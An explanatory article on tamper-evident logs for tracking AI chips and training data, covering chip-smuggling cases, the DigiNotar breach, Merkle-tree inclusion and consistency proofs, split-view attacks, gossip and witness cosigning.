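# Tamper-evident custody logs for AI compute and data

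## Why records about AI chips and data need protection from the people who keep them

A tamper-evident log is a record that only grows, and outsiders can detect any change to its past entries, even one made by its keeper. Web browsers have relied on such logs for years to expose fraudulent website certificates. AI governance researchers want to use them to track the specialised chips that train and run AI systems (often called compute) and the data those systems learn from. Such a custody log gains a dated entry each time a chip or dataset changes hands, and may also record what the holder did with it.

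Most information about AI chips and training data currently comes from the parties whose conduct is in question. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on computing figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical check. Training data has the same problem. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, point out that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in the description that accompanies a model.

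Chip smuggling shows why these records need protection. Between October 2024 and May 2025, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in breach of US export controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025), they falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and Hsu pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also allege that people working for a New York businessman replaced the Nvidia labels on chips in US warehouses with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts.

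An investigator who finds a relabelled chip can still read the identifier inside it and ask the manufacturer who bought it. The answer comes from an inventory database that somebody has the right to edit. The blogger nacicankaya warns in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that an employee helping smugglers could obscure which chips went astray, or erase the evidence that they ever existed. The Hsu case involved false shipping papers, not edited inventories, so this is a warning about what could happen next, but it is not far-fetched. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the accused in a larger case include a co-founder and board member of the American company that made the servers, and a general manager in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors say that the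 defendants and a customer in Southeast Asia wrote false records to get the orders past the manufacturer's own compliance staff. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that prosecutors charged a further defendant in December 2026 and tied the scheme to the Singapore company Megaspeed. These are still allegations, but the suspects include senior people at the company that keeps the records.

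### Why ordinary safeguards fail

Companies guard their records with access controls, backups and audit logs. These work reasonably well against people who lack the keeper's rights, but less well against the keeper. Access controls still let the administrator change records. The same company usually holds the backups, and when a backup disagrees with the live database, an outsider cannot tell which one was altered. An audit log lists every change, but the administrator can edit the log too. Vendors sell "write-only" storage devices as a remedy, but Crosby and Wallach objected in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that their security depends on the device operating correctly, which an outsider has to take on trust.

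The best-documented failure of this kind happened at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, which is a company that signs certificates to vouch that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke in and issued false certificates, including one for Google's domains, which someone then used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. Fox-IT, the Dutch security firm that investigated, found that the intruder had gained full administrative rights on all eight servers that issued certificates. The log files were generally stored on those same servers, and the intruder had tampered with them. Fox-IT therefore concluded in *Black Tulip* (2012) that suspicious log entries could support only inconclusive observations, and that the absence of such entries could support no conclusion.

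The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not say that the list was complete. According to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*, the serial number of the false Google certificate did not appear in DigiNotar's own records, so nobody knew how many other false certificates were missing from them. Because nobody could tell the genuine certificates from possible forgeries, the rules of the certificate system required every certificate from the affected authorities to be revoked. DigiNotar went bankrupt. If a chip maker's sales database came under similar suspicion, doubt about a few rows would extend to the whole database.

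The DigiNotar intruder came from outside, but once he had an administrator's rights, he could tamper with the records just as an insider could. The investigators lacked any trace of the records' earlier state kept where no one with those rights could tamper with it.

### Roles and tools

A log that supplies such a trace involves at least three roles. The submitter sends entries, such as a chip maker's report of a sale or an AI developer's report that it filtered a dataset. The operator runs the log. The verifier, who may be a regulator, a treaty inspector or a customer, relies on the log. One organisation can hold two roles, as when a data centre runs the log of its own workloads, so the design has to assume that the operator may cheat. Crosby and Wallach say the verifier should demand proof that individual entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions.

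Three cryptographic tools make such proofs possible.

A **hash** is a short, fixed-length fingerprint computed from data of any length. Anyone can compute it quickly, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same result. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3.

A **digital signature** is a tag on a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If a distributor signs the entry "received 100 chips on 3 March", it cannot plausibly deny making the statement later.

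A **commitment** is a published hash that binds its author to data without revealing it. A manufacturer could publish the hash of its March sales list in April and keep the list private. If a court asks for the list in September, anyone can hash what the manufacturer hands over and compare the result with the published hash. If an outsider could guess the entry, as with a short serial number, the submitter hashes it together with a secret random value called a salt.

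A commitment does not preserve the record behind it, so if the manufacturer loses or destroys the March list, no one can recover it from the hash. The court learns only that a list once existed and that the manufacturer can no longer produce it, though this is still quite useful in a dispute.

### From linked time-stamps to public logs

Hashes and signatures alone do not stop a dishonest operator from signing a false date. Haber and Stornetta (1991) addressed this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. They started with a service that keeps a copy of every document, replaced the copies with hashes to protect privacy and save space, and added a signature so that the service would not have to store anything. They then asked what would stop the service from colluding with a client.

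Their answer was to link each certificate to the one before it. When client number n submits a hash yₙ, the service returns a signed certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here t is the time, ID identifies the client, H is a hash function and L is the link. The service also tells each client who came next. Suppose that entry 41 records a sale of chips to a distributor in Texas, and the operator later wants to change the buyer. The client behind entry 42 holds a certificate that contains the hash of entry 41, the client behind entry 43 holds one that contains a hash of client 42's link, and so on. A challenger can contact these clients one after another. The operator cannot back-date a document, because other clients already hold the certificates that should contain its hash, and cannot forward-date one, because the certificate would need material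 from requests that have not yet arrived. The operator could still fabricate a chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. The scheme also fails if clients throw their certificates away.

Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. The document's hash is the seed for randomly picking k other users, who each sign and date the hash. If a fraction ε of users is dishonest, a forger must try about ε⁻ᵏ hashes to find one that picks only accomplices. With 10% dishonest users and 20 signers, that means 10²⁰ attempts. If 90% of users are dishonest, the same protection requires about 440 signers, which is cumbersome but possible.

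Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, then replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, so that checking one document among a million takes about 20 steps instead of up to a million. They proposed printing the top hash in a newspaper, which libraries in many places would preserve on microfilm. They also showed how to keep old evidence valid when a signature scheme weakens, by time-stamping the document together with its old certificate, using a stronger method, before anyone breaks the old one. This matters for chip custody records, which may have to last for many years.

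*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes how to protect a log kept on a machine that an attacker may one day capture. The method prevents the attacker from reading entries written before the capture, or from altering or destroying them undetected. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to encrypt and authenticate an entry, hashes the key to get the next key, and erases the old one. An attacker who seizes the machine finds only the current key and cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys. For AI governance, the weak point is the trusted computer, because whoever holds the starting key could forge the whole log. That is acceptable inside one company, but two rival governments would be unlikely to agree on who should hold the key.

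Certificate Transparency avoids shared secrets by making the log public. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace its creation to the DigiNotar hack, and a team led by Google introduced it in 2013. McPherrin explains in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that certificate authorities now submit the certificates they issue to public logs, and browsers generally reject any certificate that lacks proof of submission. An authority can still issue a false certificate for Google's domains, but it is of little use unless it appears in a log, where Google can find it. Browsers enforce this logging, but nothing so far does the same for AI chips, which compute just as well when they are not logged.

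### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A tamper-evident record can be altered, but not unnoticed, whereas a tamper-proof record could not be altered at all. Certificate Transparency aims only to be tamper-evident, and Ansari argues that hardware controls on AI should do the same. His taxonomy sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by function and readiness. It rates cloud billing records as usable now, a chip registry as near-term, and a requirement that several governments cryptographically approve a training run before it starts as speculative.

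The argument depends on who the adversary is. Commercial firms that want to avoid reporting will mostly exploit weak firmware or disguise their workloads. Well-funded non-state groups can also measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets, or disturb its voltage to make a check fail. A state can go further and rewire individual chips with a focused ion beam in a specialised laboratory. No affordable design withstands that, but each chip must be altered separately, and Ansari considers this economically implausible across thousands of chips. He concludes that protection should make cheating cost more than compliance for firms and non-state groups, and should leave traces that inspectors can find when a state cheats. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work on similar terms. They compare declared nuclear material with what they find on site, but have no power to shut down a reactor.

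This seems right, with two reservations. Ansari himself considers a backdoor planted during design or manufacturing the more serious threat from states, because it would spread through a whole production run and checks for later tampering would not reveal it. Evidence also arrives after the fact. In the March 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. An inspector who checked the log every quarter would have learned of the shipments only after the servers were running.

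### What custody means for a chip and for a dataset

A chip can be in only one place at a time, so custody of a chip means possession, and its custody record lists its holders one after another. Chips can therefore be accounted for in the same way as nuclear material. If a company received 1,000 chips, sold 300 and can show an inspector 600, then 100 are missing.

Such a sum doesn't work for data, because someone who copies a dataset leaves the original where it was, and the holder may never know. Ansari notes that the weights of a trained model also lack the physical constraints on fissile material, though the size of the largest models, which can reach terabytes, may make copying somewhat easier to detect. Custody of a dataset therefore has to mean something weaker, a record of which exact version existed at a given time, where it came from, who received access to it and what they changed.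 A log can support a claim that a developer held a particular version on a particular day, but it cannot show that nobody else has a copy.

Data is easier to match to its record than a chip is, because a dataset's hash is computed from its content. An inspector can recompute the hash and check that the log entry matches the file. A chip's identity has to be marked on it or built into it, and labels can be removed. Prosecutors in the March 2026 case say that two men used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers before a government inspection.

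A log protects a record about chips or data only from the moment the record is committed. Haber and Stornetta wrote in 1991 that, in general, a time-stamp is evidence only that a document is not back-dated. It shows that the document existed by the time of the stamp, but not how long before that someone wrote it or whether its contents are true. If Hsu's false shipping papers had gone into a log, the log would have preserved them unchanged. It would also have fixed who submitted them and when, which has some value to a prosecutor.

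The time between an event and the commitment of its record to the log can be shortened. Haber and Stornetta imagined a telephone switch that could not connect a call without linking information from the previous one, so that the call and its time-stamp became a single event. A chip sale could come close to this if the warehouse released a crate only after the seller and buyer had both signed the entry, though their signatures would not prove that the crate contained real chips.

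## How a Merkle log proves that an entry is present and that earlier entries are unchanged

Once a seller and a buyer have signed an entry, the operator has to store it so that nobody, including the operator, can alter it unnoticed. The simplest structure for this is a hash chain, in which each entry carries the hash of the one before. Haber and Stornetta's linked certificates formed a chain of this kind. Crosby and Wallach write the rule as

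Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ || Xₙ),

where Xₙ is entry number n, Cₙ is a hash that depends on the whole log up to that entry, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end.

A chip maker's log records eight sales, numbered 0 to 7, and a regulator has saved C₇, the last value in the chain. If someone later changes the buyer in record 2, C₂ changes, and so does every value after it, because each is computed from the one before. When the regulator recomputes the chain from the altered records, the result differs from the saved C₇. Deleting, inserting or reordering records has the same effect.

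Checking that a chain contains an entry is laborious because the verifier has to work through every later entry. Suppose the buyer of the 64 chips in record 4 holds C₇ and wants to know whether the log contains the sale. The operator has to send C₃ and records 5, 6 and 7 so that the buyer can compute C₄, C₅, C₆ and C₇ in turn. That is only four steps, but in a log of 80 million entries, a randomly chosen entry has on average about 40 million others after it. Crosby and Wallach put the resulting proof at 800 MB, with hashes of 20 bytes each. Comparing an old version of the chain with a new one is just as laborious, because the verifier needs every entry added in between.

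Maniatis and Baker had tried to shorten the walk along the chain by adding links that skip many entries. Crosby and Wallach objected that a dishonest operator could falsify these links, so a newcomer would have to read the entire log before relying on them. Crosby and Wallach accept plain chains when there are few entries or when every auditor receives all of them anyway. A plain chain might therefore suit a regulator with a full copy of a chip registry, but not a customer checking one purchase, who would also see other people's sales along the way.

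### Building the tree

A Merkle tree avoids the walk by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Ralph Merkle introduced the idea in his 1979 doctoral thesis, according to the programmer Russ Cox's *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019). The usual formulas for logs come from Certificate Transparency. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical specifications, first issued them as RFC 6962. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, replaced that document and wrote out the checking algorithms step by step, but kept the same tree. The logging project Sigsum notes in its code that the RFC 9162 consistency check uses the same proof technique as RFC 6962.

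There are two formulas, one for records and one for the nodes above them:

```
leaf:  h(i)  = H(0x00 || record i)
node:  h     = H(0x01 || left child || right child)
```

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. With h(4..5) standing for the node above records 4 and 5, the eight sales give this tree:

```
                      h(0..7)
                 /               \
          h(0..3)                 h(4..7)
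          /     \                 /     \
     h(0..1)   h(2..3)       h(4..5)   h(6..7)
      /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
   h(0) h(1) h(2) h(3)     h(4) h(5) h(6) h(7)
```

The root, h(0..7), depends on every record. The operator signs the root together with the size of the log, and the signed pair is called a checkpoint.

The prefixes stop anyone from passing off a record as a node or a node as a record. Without them, a dishonest submitter could write two sales records, keep both private, and send the operator an entry consisting only of their two hashes side by side. The hash of that entry would equal the hash of a node with the two private records beneath it. The submitter could later produce one of the private records with a valid-looking proof that it had been in the log all along. Readers of the log would have seen only 64 random-looking bytes, which would attract no attention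 in a custody log that stores hashes to protect trade secrets.

With the prefixes, the trick works only if the submitter finds two different inputs with the same hash. Laurie and colleagues therefore require leaves and nodes to be hashed differently. A verifier could also catch the trick by comparing the length of each proof with the size of the log, but the prefixes protect verifiers who forget this check.

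Under RFC 9162, the shape of the tree depends only on the number of entries, which is usually not a power of two. A log of n entries is split so that the first k go on the left and the rest on the right, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n. Each side is then split the same way. For example, six entries split into four and two, while seven split into four and three, and the three split into two and one.

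Some designs instead pair a leftover record with a copy of itself. A log of seven sales then has the same root as a log of eight in which the last sale appears twice, which is a problem if the log is used to count chips. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) uses this pairing in a prototype that logs the decisions of a program screening requests to an AI system. The prototype removes the ambiguity by also signing the number of records.

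Extending the tree takes few new hashes. When record 6 arrives, the operator stores one, h(6). Record 7 requires four, because it adds its own leaf and completes h(6..7), h(4..7) and h(0..7). Cox points out that the average is just under two per record. A completed node never changes, so h(0..3) stays the same however long the log grows. The root of a six-record log is temporary, because it joins h(0..3) directly to h(4..5), and that pairing disappears when record 6 arrives.

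### Proving that record 4 is present

The buyer of the 64 chips has a copy of record 4 and a checkpoint for the log of eight. The operator sends three hashes, h(5), h(6..7) and h(0..3), and the buyer computes:

```
h(4)    = H(0x00 || record 4)
h(4..5) = H(0x01 || h(4)    || h(5))
h(4..7) = H(0x01 || h(4..5) || h(6..7))
h(0..7) = H(0x01 || h(0..3) || h(4..7))
```

If the last line equals the root in the checkpoint, the log contains record 4. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. For a different record to pass this check, say one for 46 chips instead of 64, the operator would have to find different inputs that produce the same output at one of these steps, which is infeasible.

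The proof also fixes the record's position, because a proof for any other position would combine the hashes in a different order. The record is at position 4, which is 100 in binary. The buyer reads the digits from right to left, placing the next hash from the proof on the right for each 0 and on the left for each 1. This puts h(5) and then h(6..7) on the right, and then h(0..3) on the left. The buyer sees hashes of the other seven sales but not the sales themselves, which stay private if the submitters salted them.

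An inclusion proof is small enough to send with the logged item. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, builds public logging into website certificates, so that each certificate arrives with its proof. The paperwork for a crate of chips could also include an inclusion proof.

### Proving that the log only grew

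An inclusion proof tells the buyer about one record in one version of the log. The regulator has a different worry, that the operator has rewritten old records since the last inspection. Suppose the regulator saved the root when the log held six records. Call it R₆. The log now holds eight, and the operator presents a new root, R₈. The operator also sends h(4..5), h(6..7) and h(0..3), and the regulator computes both roots from them:

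```
R₆ = H(0x01 || h(0..3) || h(4..5))
R₈ = H(0x01 || h(0..3) || H(0x01 || h(4..5) || h(6..7)))
```

The regulator compares the first result with the saved root and the second with the new root. If both match, the six old records are in the new log, unchanged and in the same order, because R₈ is computed from the same hashes as R₆, plus h(6..7). The three hashes are called a consistency proof, and they let the regulator confirm this without reading any records.

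The number of hashes in the proof depends on how many records the old log held. If the regulator had saved the root at four records, the proof would need only h(4..7), because the root of the four-record log is h(0..3) and the regulator already has it. Growing from seven records to eight requires four hashes: h(6), h(7), h(4..5) and h(0..3). Google (2022) published tests that list the expected hashes for many such cases, and the builder of a custody log can check new code against them.

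The same three hashes would also pass this calculation if the operator falsely claimed that the new log held seven records instead of eight, because a lone h(6) would occupy the same place in the tree as h(6..7). This is one reason to sign the size along with the root. A monitor who downloads all the records and rebuilds the tree can then show that the signed size is false.

### What happens when someone changes record 2

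After the regulator's inspection, the operator changes the buyer of the 200 chips in record 2 and rebuilds the tree. This changes h(2), h(2..3), h(0..3) and the root. The last two become h′(0..3) and R₈′.

The buyer of record 4 does not notice that record 2 was altered. The operator sends h′(0..3) in place of h(0..3), the calculation ends at R₈′, and the proof is valid because record 4 is unchanged. The altered record 2 also has a valid inclusion proof under R₈′.

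The regulator's consistency check fails whichever hash the operator sends. If the operator sends h′(0..3), the calculation for the new log correctly gives R₈′, but the calculation for the old log does not give the saved R₆. If the operator sends the original h(0..3), the calculation for the old log gives R₆, but the calculation for the new log gives R₈ instead of R₈′. Any third value that satisfied both comparisons would produce a collision in the hash function.

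The real buyer of the 200 chips could also expose the change by asking for an inclusion proof of the original record 2, because the operator can no longer produce one. This works only if the buyer keeps the record and asks for the proof, and a buyer who is complicit in the fraud will do neither.

A failed consistency check shows the regulator that something among the first six records has changed, but not which record. The regulator can find it only if someone kept the old tree, or the old records from which to rebuild it. Comparing the old and new trees from the top down then leads from h(0..3) to h(2..3) and to record 2. In a log of a million entries, about 20 such comparisons locate a single altered record. If nobody outside the operator kept a copy, the regulator can prove that the operator cheated but cannot recover the buyer's name.

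### How large the proofs are

Each level of the tree adds one hash to an inclusion proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. Laurie and colleagues give a limit one hash higher for a consistency proof. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes.

| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof, at most | Consistency proof, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 hashes, 96 bytes | 4 hashes, 128 bytes |
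| 10,000 | 14 hashes, 448 bytes | 15 hashes, 480 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 21 hashes, 672 bytes |
| 100 million | 27 hashes, 864 bytes | 28 hashes, 896 bytes |

These sizes leave out the record itself and the signed checkpoint. They match measurements from working software. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log of the actions that AI agents take on a user's computer. When the log held 10,000 entries, its inclusion proofs were 448 bytes. Beshane measured about 4 microseconds to check a proof for one entry among 100,000 on an Apple M4 Pro computer.

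### What each proof assumes

Both proofs assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Preventing people from matching an existing hash is not enough, because a dishonest submitter can prepare two records in advance. If a record naming a university as the buyer had the same hash as one naming a smuggler, the submitter could log the first and later produce the second with a valid proof. Researchers demonstrated collisions of this general kind for SHA-1, an older hash function, in 2017. Cox wrote two years later that experts believed SHA-256 to be sound, but that it too would eventually be broken. A custody log meant to last for decades therefore needs a plan for moving to a stronger function before its current one is broken, similar to the renewal that Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed for time-stamps.

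The other assumption is that the verifier holds a genuine root. To check an inclusion proof, the buyer needs the size of the log and one root that comes from the operator. In practice, the buyer checks the signature with a public key obtained independently. Beshane's verifier, for example, never accepts a key merely because it came with the signature.

To check a consistency proof, the regulator needs an old root and a new one, and the old one has to come from the regulator's own files or from someone the regulator trusts. If the operator supplies the old root during the inspection, the operator could have just made both roots, and the check shows only that they are consistent with each other.

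Given these assumptions, an inclusion proof establishes that the log with this root contains exactly these bytes at this position, and a consistency proof establishes that one log is the beginning of another. Neither proof shows that the sale took place, that record 4 is the latest record about those chips, or that other people received the same root. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator could show different versions of the log to different clients, and they leave the remedies to other work.

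### A log whose operator nobody trusts

Crosby and Wallach worked out much of this in 2009. They assumed that the log's operator might be dishonest from the first day, whereas earlier work, including Schneier and Kelsey's, mostly assumed a machine that behaves honestly until an intruder takes it over. They trusted clients only while those clients were sending in events, and they needed at least one honest auditor.

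They consider a log tamper-evident if two valid proofs can never contradict each other. Suppose the operator has proved that an old log is the beginning of a new one, and that record 2 names one buyer in the old log. It must then be unable to prove that record 2 names a different buyer in the new log. They also required clients to pass each signed root to auditors as soon as they receive it. Otherwise a client, such as a chip buyer with something to hide, could later conspire with the operator to change its own entry.

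The history tree they proposed is essentially the tree of RFC 9162, though it handles incomplete trees differently. They also found a way to prove that a search result is complete. Each node carries a summary of the records below it, such as the largest sale, and the hashes include this summary.

If the regulator asks for every sale of more than 100 chips, the operator returns record 2, with 200 chips, and three nodes that cover all the other records: h(3) with a maximum of 16, h(0..1) with a maximum of 40 and h(4..7) with a maximum of 64. Since each maximum is below 100, none of these nodes can cover a sale of more than 100 chips. An ordinary Merkle log has no comparable way to show that the answer is complete, and this seems like the most useful idea in the paper for export control. However, the operator has to choose the summaries when the log begins, and somebody has to check that they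 match the records. A smuggler could also stay below the threshold by splitting one sale of 200 chips into ten sales of 20.

Crosby and Wallach tested the design on system logs from their department's servers at Rice University, replaying four million events 20 times. Their prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core of a desktop computer. Signing the roots took 83% of the processing time, and the rate rose to 10,500 events per second when signing was moved elsewhere. The real servers had produced about ten events per second.

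In the prototype, a proof for a random event averaged 3,100 bytes. This is more than one would expect from the table above, because each node carried 20 bytes of summaries as well as a 20-byte hash, and a self-contained proof could include two paths through the tree. These figures are dated, and the prototype used SHA-1, which is unsuitable for a new log.

### Present speeds

Today's Merkle logs run faster and have had far more use. Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports that the company's current log software handles more than 10,000 entries per second on a local file system and 5,000 on Google's cloud, while the Swiss company IPng Networks reports reaching 18,000. *Running production-grade logs safely with Tessera* (Boneff and Ng, 2025) says that speed depends on the storage system and the budget. Existing certificate logs receive roughly 300 certificates per second, according to Transparency.dev's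 *Introducing TesseraCT*. At that rate a log receives more than nine billion entries a year, so the software could easily handle a registry of chip sales.

A busy server in a data centre produces events far faster than a company sells chips, so its logging system has to be much faster too. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that records the requests programs make to a server's operating system. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on ordinary work. Speed also affects how complete the record is, since an overloaded logger drops events, and cryptography can't make up for missing entries. In the stress tests, Nitro lost at most 2.2% of its data, whereas QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98%.

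Nitro reaches these speeds without a Merkle tree. Like Schneier and Kelsey's method, it relies on a starting secret shared with an auditor and a key that changes after every event. The server uses the current key to compute a short tag for each event and adds the tag to a running total, which the auditor can recompute.

Nitro also stores an encrypted copy of the running total from time to time, so the auditor can tell how far the log is intact. The copy must be encrypted to prevent an attack that was possible on KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stored its tags in readable form. An intruder could delete the latest events and put back an old tag as the current one.

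This protects a data centre against intruders, but the data centre could still deceive a regulator. Like Schneier and Kelsey, Zhao and colleagues assume that the machine follows the protocol until the break-in and that whoever holds the starting secret is honest. A data centre could still use the two methods together, with Nitro recording events as they happen and a Merkle log committing to them every minute or so. The regulator would then need to worry only about changes the data centre made before each commitment.

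### If nobody kept an old root

If no one outside has saved a root, the operator can change record 2, rebuild the tree from the altered records, and sign the new root. Every record in the new tree will have a valid inclusion proof. The operator can even build a matching six-record tree and prove that the new log extends it. Someone who examines only the new log cannot tell that it replaced another.

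Zhang concedes that the log of AI agents' actions has no defence against a person with full rights on the computer, who can stop the program, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree. Beshane excludes a similar attack, in which the operator restores an older but valid copy of the log and continues from there. Only someone with a record of the longer log could detect that the later entries are missing.

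Crosby and Wallach conclude that a root protects nothing if the operator knows that nobody will ever check it. Every root needs some chance of being audited, though not every auditor has to check every root. Suppose auditors check a random 5% of roots. An operator who falsifies 100 roots has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of escaping detection, while one who falsifies a single root has a 95% chance. Random checks are therefore likely to catch repeated fraud but will usually miss a single diverted shipment, which in the chip trade may be worth many millions of dollars.

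Cox describes a client that stores only the size and root of the latest log it has received. Before accepting a newer record, the client fetches the current checkpoint and requests a consistency proof between the stored root and the new one. It replaces the stored root only if the proof is valid, then requests an inclusion proof for the record. The client can safely discard older roots because each new root covers everything the earlier ones did.

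A regulator still has a reason to keep old roots. The latest root can prove that a sale is in the log, but proving that it was already there in March requires a root saved in March. Ten years of daily roots take up about 117 kilobytes, not counting signatures.

Outsiders can detect only changes made after the operator first shares a root. If the chip maker runs its log privately for two years and then gives the regulator a root, the regulator can detect later changes to those two years of records but not changes the company made beforehand. A buyer who deals with the company once has no earlier root and depends on roots that others have kept. The buyer can, however, save the checkpoint, which the operator signed, and the three hashes that came with record 4. If the operator later removes the sale, the saved checkpoint and hashes prove that the log once contained it.

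## How outsiders detect a log operator who shows different versions to different people

A saved checkpoint protects a buyer if the operator later rewrites the log, but not if the operator gave the buyer and the inspector different logs from the start. Such a split view passes every check described so far.

Suppose a distributor runs a registry of AI chips. It holds six entries, and an inspector and a buyer have each saved the root, R₆. The distributor wants the inspector to believe that chip 4471 is in a Texas data centre, while secretly selling the same chip to the buyer, who will first look in the registry to see whether anyone else holds it. The distributor therefore writes two versions of record 6:

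```
version A, for the inspector:  record 6 = "chip 4471 installed in Texas"
version B, for the buyer:      record 6 = "chip 9020 returned for repair"
```

Record 7 is the same in both. The distributor builds a tree for each version and signs two checkpoints, each for a log of eight entries:

```
root A = H(0x01 || h(0..3) || H(0x01 || h(4..5) || h(6..7)))
root B = H(0x01 || h(0..3) || H(0x01 || h(4..5) || h′(6..7)))
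```

The inspector asks for proof that the entry about chip 4471 is present, and receives h(7), h(4..5) and h(0..3), which lead to root A. The buyer asks for proof that the log has only grown since R₆, and receives h(4..5), h′(6..7) and h(0..3), which lead to both R₆ and root B. The inspector's consistency check passes in the same way. The buyer can download all eight records, rebuild the tree and find no mention of chip 4471. Every proof is valid because each version is a properly built log. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) points out that an operator can always show different versions to clients who talk only to the operator.

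The distributor must now maintain two logs permanently, because no consistency proof can connect root A to any later root of version B. A single checkpoint sent to the wrong person exposes the fraud. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft about logs of encryption keys, describes such a fork as permanent and easily detectable, though it is easy to detect only if the two sides compare what they received.

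### Why two signatures are enough to convict

A log of eight entries has only one root. If the inspector and the buyer compare their checkpoints and find two roots for the same log at the same size, both with valid signatures, then whoever holds the operator's key signed two histories. A checkpoint takes 112 bytes in the format that Meiklejohn and colleagues use, so the evidence against the operator is 224 bytes plus a public key. This evidence holds even if the buyer is a smuggler or the inspector works for a hostile government, because neither can forge the operator's signature. The operator can still claim that someone stole the key, but a stolen key is an equally good reason to stop relying on the log. The inspector and the buyer cannot tell from the two checkpoints which version is true.

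Checkpoints of different sizes are harder to compare. If the inspector's checkpoint covers eight entries and the buyer's covers twelve, they have to ask the operator for a consistency proof, and an operator who cannot produce one may blame a technical fault. Anyone who has all twelve entries can check without the operator's help. If the twelve entries hash to the buyer's signed root but the first eight don't hash to the inspector's, the operator has signed two conflicting versions of the log.

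### Gossip between clients

The obvious defence is for clients to exchange checkpoints, a practice called gossip. *Gossiping in CT*, by Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, described three ways for web browsers to do this. A browser could send the logs' signed promises back through the websites it visits, use websites as pools where browsers and auditors leave and collect checkpoints, or report directly to an auditor it trusts. The draft standard expired. In 2020 Meiklejohn and colleagues found almost no gossip in use, probably because the proposals required changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication among many parties, or a blockchain.

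A small working example exists for the programming language Go. Google logs a hash of each version of the packages that Go programmers download. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* lets a programmer upload the latest checkpoint stored on their computer and reports whether it is consistent with the log that the auditor received. By mid-February 2026, the auditor had verified a log of about 50 million entries.

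Gossip, in which users compare the versions of the log they were shown, works for programmers because they have every reason to check. But a person buying a chip of doubtful origin has good reasons not to contact an inspector, and the distributor can choose whom to deceive. Gossip could easily miss an operator who showed a false version to one customer, though it would probably catch one who deceived hundreds.

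### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that checks each new checkpoint before clients rely on it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof.
3. If both are valid, the witness signs the new checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one.
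4. The operator attaches this extra signature, or cosignature, to the checkpoint and passes both to clients, who check them without contacting the witness.

In the example, a witness that has signed R₆ will accept version A. If the operator then submits version B, the witness refuses, because no proof can connect two different roots for a log of eight entries. The witness also now holds both signed checkpoints, which are the evidence against the operator.

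The witness does little work because it stores one checkpoint per log and never reads the entries. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the specification that most current witnesses follow, defines a dated cosignature on a checkpoint as a statement that this was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen at the stated time. The witness may not have seen every version. The operator can send version A to one honest witness and version B to another, and both will sign, so clients need signatures from several witnesses.

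### How many witnesses a log needs

Suppose there are n witnesses, and clients accept a checkpoint only with signatures from at least k of them. For a split view, the operator needs k signatures on each version, or 2k in total. An honest witness signs only one version, while a dishonest one may sign both. If f witnesses are dishonest, the operator can collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f signatures. The split view succeeds when n + f is at least 2k, which means when

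f ≥ 2k − n.

The log stalls when fewer than k witnesses respond, so it takes n − k + 1 silent ones to stop it.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Silent witnesses needed to stall the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 1 |

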